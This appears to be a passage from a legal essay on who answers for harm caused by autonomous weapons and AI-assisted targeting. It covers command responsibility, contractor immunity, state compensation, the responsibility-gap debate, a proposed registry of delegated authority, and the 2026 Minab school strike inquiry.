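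The second element causes the most trouble with autonomous weapons. If a target-recognition system mistakes an ambulance for a rocket launcher and the operator followed orders in good faith, no subordinate has committed a crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Even a careless operator has probably not committed a war crime, since the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. A court could try to treat the weapon as a subordinate, but the defence would point out that Article 22 of the Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

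The doctrine of command responsibility applies as usual when a person misuses an autonomous system. If an operator adds civilians to a drone's target list and the captain finds out and does nothing, the captain is liable just as he would be if the operator had used a rifle. A technical adviser is rarely liable in this way, because she is not the operator's superior.

### Other routes to liability

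A prosecutor can instead charge the commander with his own crime, such as ordering an unlawful attack. It is harder to convict a commander who was only reckless. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case (2003) that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, but the Rome Statute's standard of intent and knowledge makes that reading harder to support. A commander who launches a drone after learning that nobody can predict what it will hit might therefore be convicted in one court but not in another.

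Article 92 of the U.S. Uniform Code of Military Justice covers service members who neglect duties they knew or should have known about, whether or not anyone dies. It applies to uniformed advisers as well as commanders, and it can apply to a contractor's engineer who accompanies American forces in the field during a declared war or contingency operation. Outside those conditions, the engineer's liability would depend mainly on her contract and on ordinary civil and criminal law. An honest mistake should not make any of these people criminals.

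American law gives weapon makers considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded contractors from claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. The last condition gives a manufacturer a reason to disclose how its target recogniser fails. But claims arising from combat may fail even if the contractor did not meet these conditions. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit over Iran Air Flight 655 against the government and companies that had helped build Aegis.

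A civil case may clarify what AI developers owe the public outside war. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), an Australian-focused proposal for legal controls on AI, briefly describes a suit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The suit does not concern a weapon sold to an army, so a ruling against OpenAI would not remove the protection that military contractors have.

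The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict that violates the rules must pay compensation if the case demands it. A claimant must show that the state breached an obligation, but need not identify a guilty individual. State responsibility therefore fits machine errors better than command responsibility does. However, a reasonable mistake may not breach any obligation, and few victims have a court that will hear their claims. Governments sometimes agree to pay without admitting liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it settled Iran's case over Flight 655 and agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims.

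### When a commander ignores sound advice

Suppose an engineer tells a commander that a drone's recogniser mistook ambulances for rocket launchers in two of ten trials. The commander still sends the drone into a valley with a field hospital, and it destroys an ambulance. Because he made the decision himself, a prosecutor would not need to rely on command responsibility. Article 57 of the Protocol requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and he would struggle to show that he did. Whether he committed a crime depends on what he believed. If he had good reason to think the hospital had moved the day before, he may have made a tragic but lawful mistake.

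A general who knew that a commander under him was about to launch an unlawful attack and let it happen could also be liable under Article 86. Command responsibility fits here because the commander who committed the breach is the general's subordinate.

If the drone had killed a friendly pilot instead, the law of war would provide little basis for holding the commander responsible, because its rules on attacks mainly protect civilians and enemies who can no longer fight. The commander would be held accountable under military discipline or his own country's homicide law.

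Investigators would need the text of the warning, proof of when it reached him, and the reasons he gave before the launch. A dissent record would contain all three. Without them, the two sides will later remember the exchange differently. A dispute over an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026 shows the problem, although no AI was at fault. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism* reports that a wounded major accused Army leaders of ignoring warnings about the post's weak defences, while the Army's investigators found that "[e]very effort was made" to prevent deaths.

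The Kuwait investigation did not recommend disciplining anyone. An official said the investigators were establishing facts, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different kind of inquiry (*Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*, Associated Press, carried by WSOC-TV). So when nobody is disciplined after an accident, that is weak evidence that nobody deserved to be.

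### When a commander follows wrong advice

Suppose the engineer wrongly says that the recogniser works in snow, and the drone hits a farm vehicle. The commander has a strong defence to a criminal charge, because under Article 32 of the Rome Statute a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means he lacked the required intent. He could still face discipline if he ignored an obvious reason for doubt, such as a test report that listed only desert sites. He would also remain accountable for the mission in the broader sense used in Australian doctrine, which does not depend on fault.

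The consequences for the engineer depend on why she was wrong. If she made a reasonable inference from limited tests, she owes the commander an explanation and perhaps needs more training. If she never opened the test report, a uniformed engineer could face discipline, and a contractor or her company could face a legal claim. If she lied to protect the programme, she may have committed a crime. If the maker gave her false test results, investigators should investigate the maker.

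A bad outcome does not prove that the advice was bad. If an engineer rates each of ten weapons as 30% likely to fail, about three failures would match her estimate. Punishing her for them would be foolish, because she would soon rate everything as dangerous. The record should therefore show what evidence she had at the time, which software version it covered and how sure she said she was.

### When an approved stop exposes friendly forces

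The convoy's duty engineer disarms Boat 3, as the captain's order allows, because it has tracked a friendly vessel as hostile. Four minutes later an enemy speedboat gets through on Boat 3's side of the convoy and damages a merchant ship. International criminal law hardly covers this case, because disarming the boat harmed only the engineer's own side.

The captain should answer for the stop because he approved it. His superiors could discipline him if he chose the trigger carelessly or left no other vessel to cover the gap. The engineer should not be punished if she kept to the order and acted honestly. She should lose that protection if she disarmed the boat for a reason the order didn't cover, or if she told nobody and the captain went on relying on a boat that could not shoot.

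The captain also accepted some needless stops when he set the threshold for disarming the boat, so he cannot fairly punish the engineer for this one.

Injured American sailors would have trouble suing their government, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that service members cannot claim for injuries incident to their service. An internal inquiry may be their only way to learn what happened. Investigators would need the signed order, the boat's tracking data, and the times of the stop and of the engineer's report to the captain. With both times, they could separate the harm caused by the stop from the harm caused by reporting it late.

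### When nobody uses an available stop

A ship's gun is in automatic mode when an airliner approaches. The operator can see that the track matches a civil flight plan but does not press the stop button. Under Article 57, those who carry out an attack must cancel or suspend it once it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

The first paragraph of Article 86, which lawyers cite less often than the second, requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act by anyone who had a duty to act, not only superiors. The wording of a stop order could therefore affect who is liable. An operator who "must" stop the gun under his orders has a much clearer duty than an engineer who "may" stop it under hers. An adviser without stop authority has at most a duty to warn.

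A grave breach has to be wilful. An operator who froze or misread the screen is more likely to face discipline or no penalty than prosecution for such a breach. The captain may bear more responsibility if he switched off the stop control, left the console unstaffed or never let the crew practise.

To judge the operator fairly, investigators would need to know what his display showed, how many seconds he had, and whether the button worked. They could then replay the data to several trained crews who do not know the outcome. If most of them also fail to stop the gun, the fault probably lies in the design or the training.

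### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could justly be blamed for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon. The programmers may have disclosed its limits, and they cannot predict the machine's own choices. The commander ordered the attack but did not control those choices. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compared it to a child soldier, who can act outside a commander's control without being fully responsible. He concluded that using these weapons would be unethical, because he thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death.

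The argument is strongest for machines whose behaviour a commander cannot predict, such as a drone that searches a valley for hours using software that changes as it learns. It is much weaker for a ship's gun that fires at any fast object within four kilometres, because a captain who turns it on near an airport has made the mistake himself.

The usual reply is that whoever deploys the weapon accepts the risk and must answer for it. Deveraux holds humans responsible for deciding to begin a mission, and cites the UN expert group's 2019 principle that accountability cannot pass to machines. That principle rules out blaming the drone, but it does not identify the person to blame. Deveraux also says that a commander or operator need not lose their job over an unintended engagement, because an investigation should look at the circumstances. This is sensible, but a sceptic could ask what it then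 means to be answerable.

Blycha and colleagues point out that under the civil law of negligence, a defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm that occurred, not exactly how it would come about. A force that fields an unpredictable drone can foresee that it may hit the wrong vehicle, so it cannot use that unpredictability as an excuse. Combat immunities may still defeat a claim.

Whether Sparrow is right depends on what "responsible" means. A force can always require the commander to explain a death, and can often discipline him. It cannot justly convict him of a war crime if he took every reasonable precaution and the drone still killed a farmer. The same gap in criminal responsibility exists when a well-made shell goes off course. Autonomous weapons may make such cases much more common, which is a good reason to limit the weapons but does not justify convicting careful commanders.

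In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite injustice. She argues that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even one with little control over it. She compares this person, who protects the technology's reputation, to the crumple zone that protects a car's driver. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

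Elish's warning applies to the proposal to give technical staff stop authority. A duty engineer with a stop button and four seconds to use it would be a convenient person to blame for a badly designed gun. But Elish describes a pattern of blame and does not show that the nearest human is always innocent. The air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes, for example, had the correct altitude in front of him. The replay test described above is one way to tell whether the person blamed was at fault.

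In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed holding states responsible for serious violations of the law of war that their autonomous weapons cause, even if no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks. Under the broader proposal, the ambulance driver's family would need to prove only which state's drone killed him, and the state would have a financial reason to test the recogniser in snow.

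The main difficulty with Crootof's proposal is getting states to agree to it. The ones that build these weapons would pay the most, and several of them already oppose a treaty with milder rules. Payments could also become a routine cost of war that changes nobody's conduct. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage the use of AI if deployers have no practical way to manage or insure against it, though that is less of a problem for a government than for a company. Still, Crootof's proposal is the only one of these that would reliably compensate victims when everyone was careful. It would work best alongside military discipline, because the next captain would not learn what to do differently from a treasury payment.

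### A register of delegated authority

Deciding who answers in all four situations depends on records, which armed forces often keep in separate, unconnected places. Australia already requires Accountable Officers to document each delegation and handover. Blycha and colleagues propose putting these documents in a digital registry and linking them to the machine.

Each AI system would have an entry linking it to the Department of Defence, the legally responsible body. The entry would name the Accountable Officer and state the limits of the delegated authority. A handover would take effect through a signed amendment to the entry. Each delegation down the chain of command would carry a digital credential that could narrow the authority but never widen it.

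The registry would also control what the system does. Lawyers and planners would write the rules of engagement and the mission plan as clauses that software can check. Before the system acted, the software would allow the action, block it or refer it to a named officer, and would log the decision with the version of the order and a digital fingerprint of the data. For some kinds of attack, several officers would each have to approve through separately run software. If the system lost contact, it would follow the clauses loaded before launch and have no authority beyond the limits they set.

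In the convoy example, this would settle which order was in force and whether the engineer followed it. It would be less useful for judging the commander who ignored a warning, unless someone logged the warning. Even then, the log could not show whether he understood it. The registry could also create a new crumple zone, because the officer named in the entry will be the easiest person to blame, even if that officer has never met the crew.

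The proposal is at an early stage. Its worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and lists empirical validation as an open question.

The Cove article suggests that after a strike recommended by AI, the unit should record the model, its stated confidence, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. A unit could start doing this almost immediately. Larger formations would collect the records and use them to improve doctrine. The article treats Articles 86 and 87 as the legal basis, which is a slight stretch, since they concern breaches by people. The record would be useful even if no breach had occurred.

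### The inquiry into the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March. By mid-October it had not published the report, although officials said the report had been almost complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The House and Senate defence bills both included provisions meant to force the report's release to Congress.

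Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg anonymously that AI played a part in the strike, but no published official finding establishes this. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the officials said some staff at U.S. Central Command relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and planning platform, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Even if the officials are right, the reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school by itself, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cautions.

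The underlying error predated the war. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst reportedly noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to that database. The advice apparently never reached anyone who could act on it, so this differs from a case in which officers ignored sound advice. Blaming the analyst would make little sense, and the officers who approved the target could say they had made an honest mistake.

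Their defence would depend on whether they did everything feasible to check. Satellite images had shown a football field and other signs of children at the site since about 2018. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site, and that Maven had helped staff cut the time they spent on target lists from hours to minutes. A commander who had set that pace, or cut those teams, might bear more responsibility than the officer who approved the strike.

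Palantir's legal position is stronger than it may look to the families. People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government remains responsible for data quality. The company has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. That suggests such a check was technically possible before the strike, but not that Palantir had a duty to provide it. A technical adviser at headquarters who knew the contract's terms could have told the planners that Maven was not checking the age of its sources.

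A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in a second strike. The White House dismissed the finding, which is neither binding nor a criminal conviction. The United States is not a party to Protocol I or the Rome Statute, so any prosecution of its officers would most likely have to start in its own courts. Prosecutors there would have an obvious starting point in the unpublished report.
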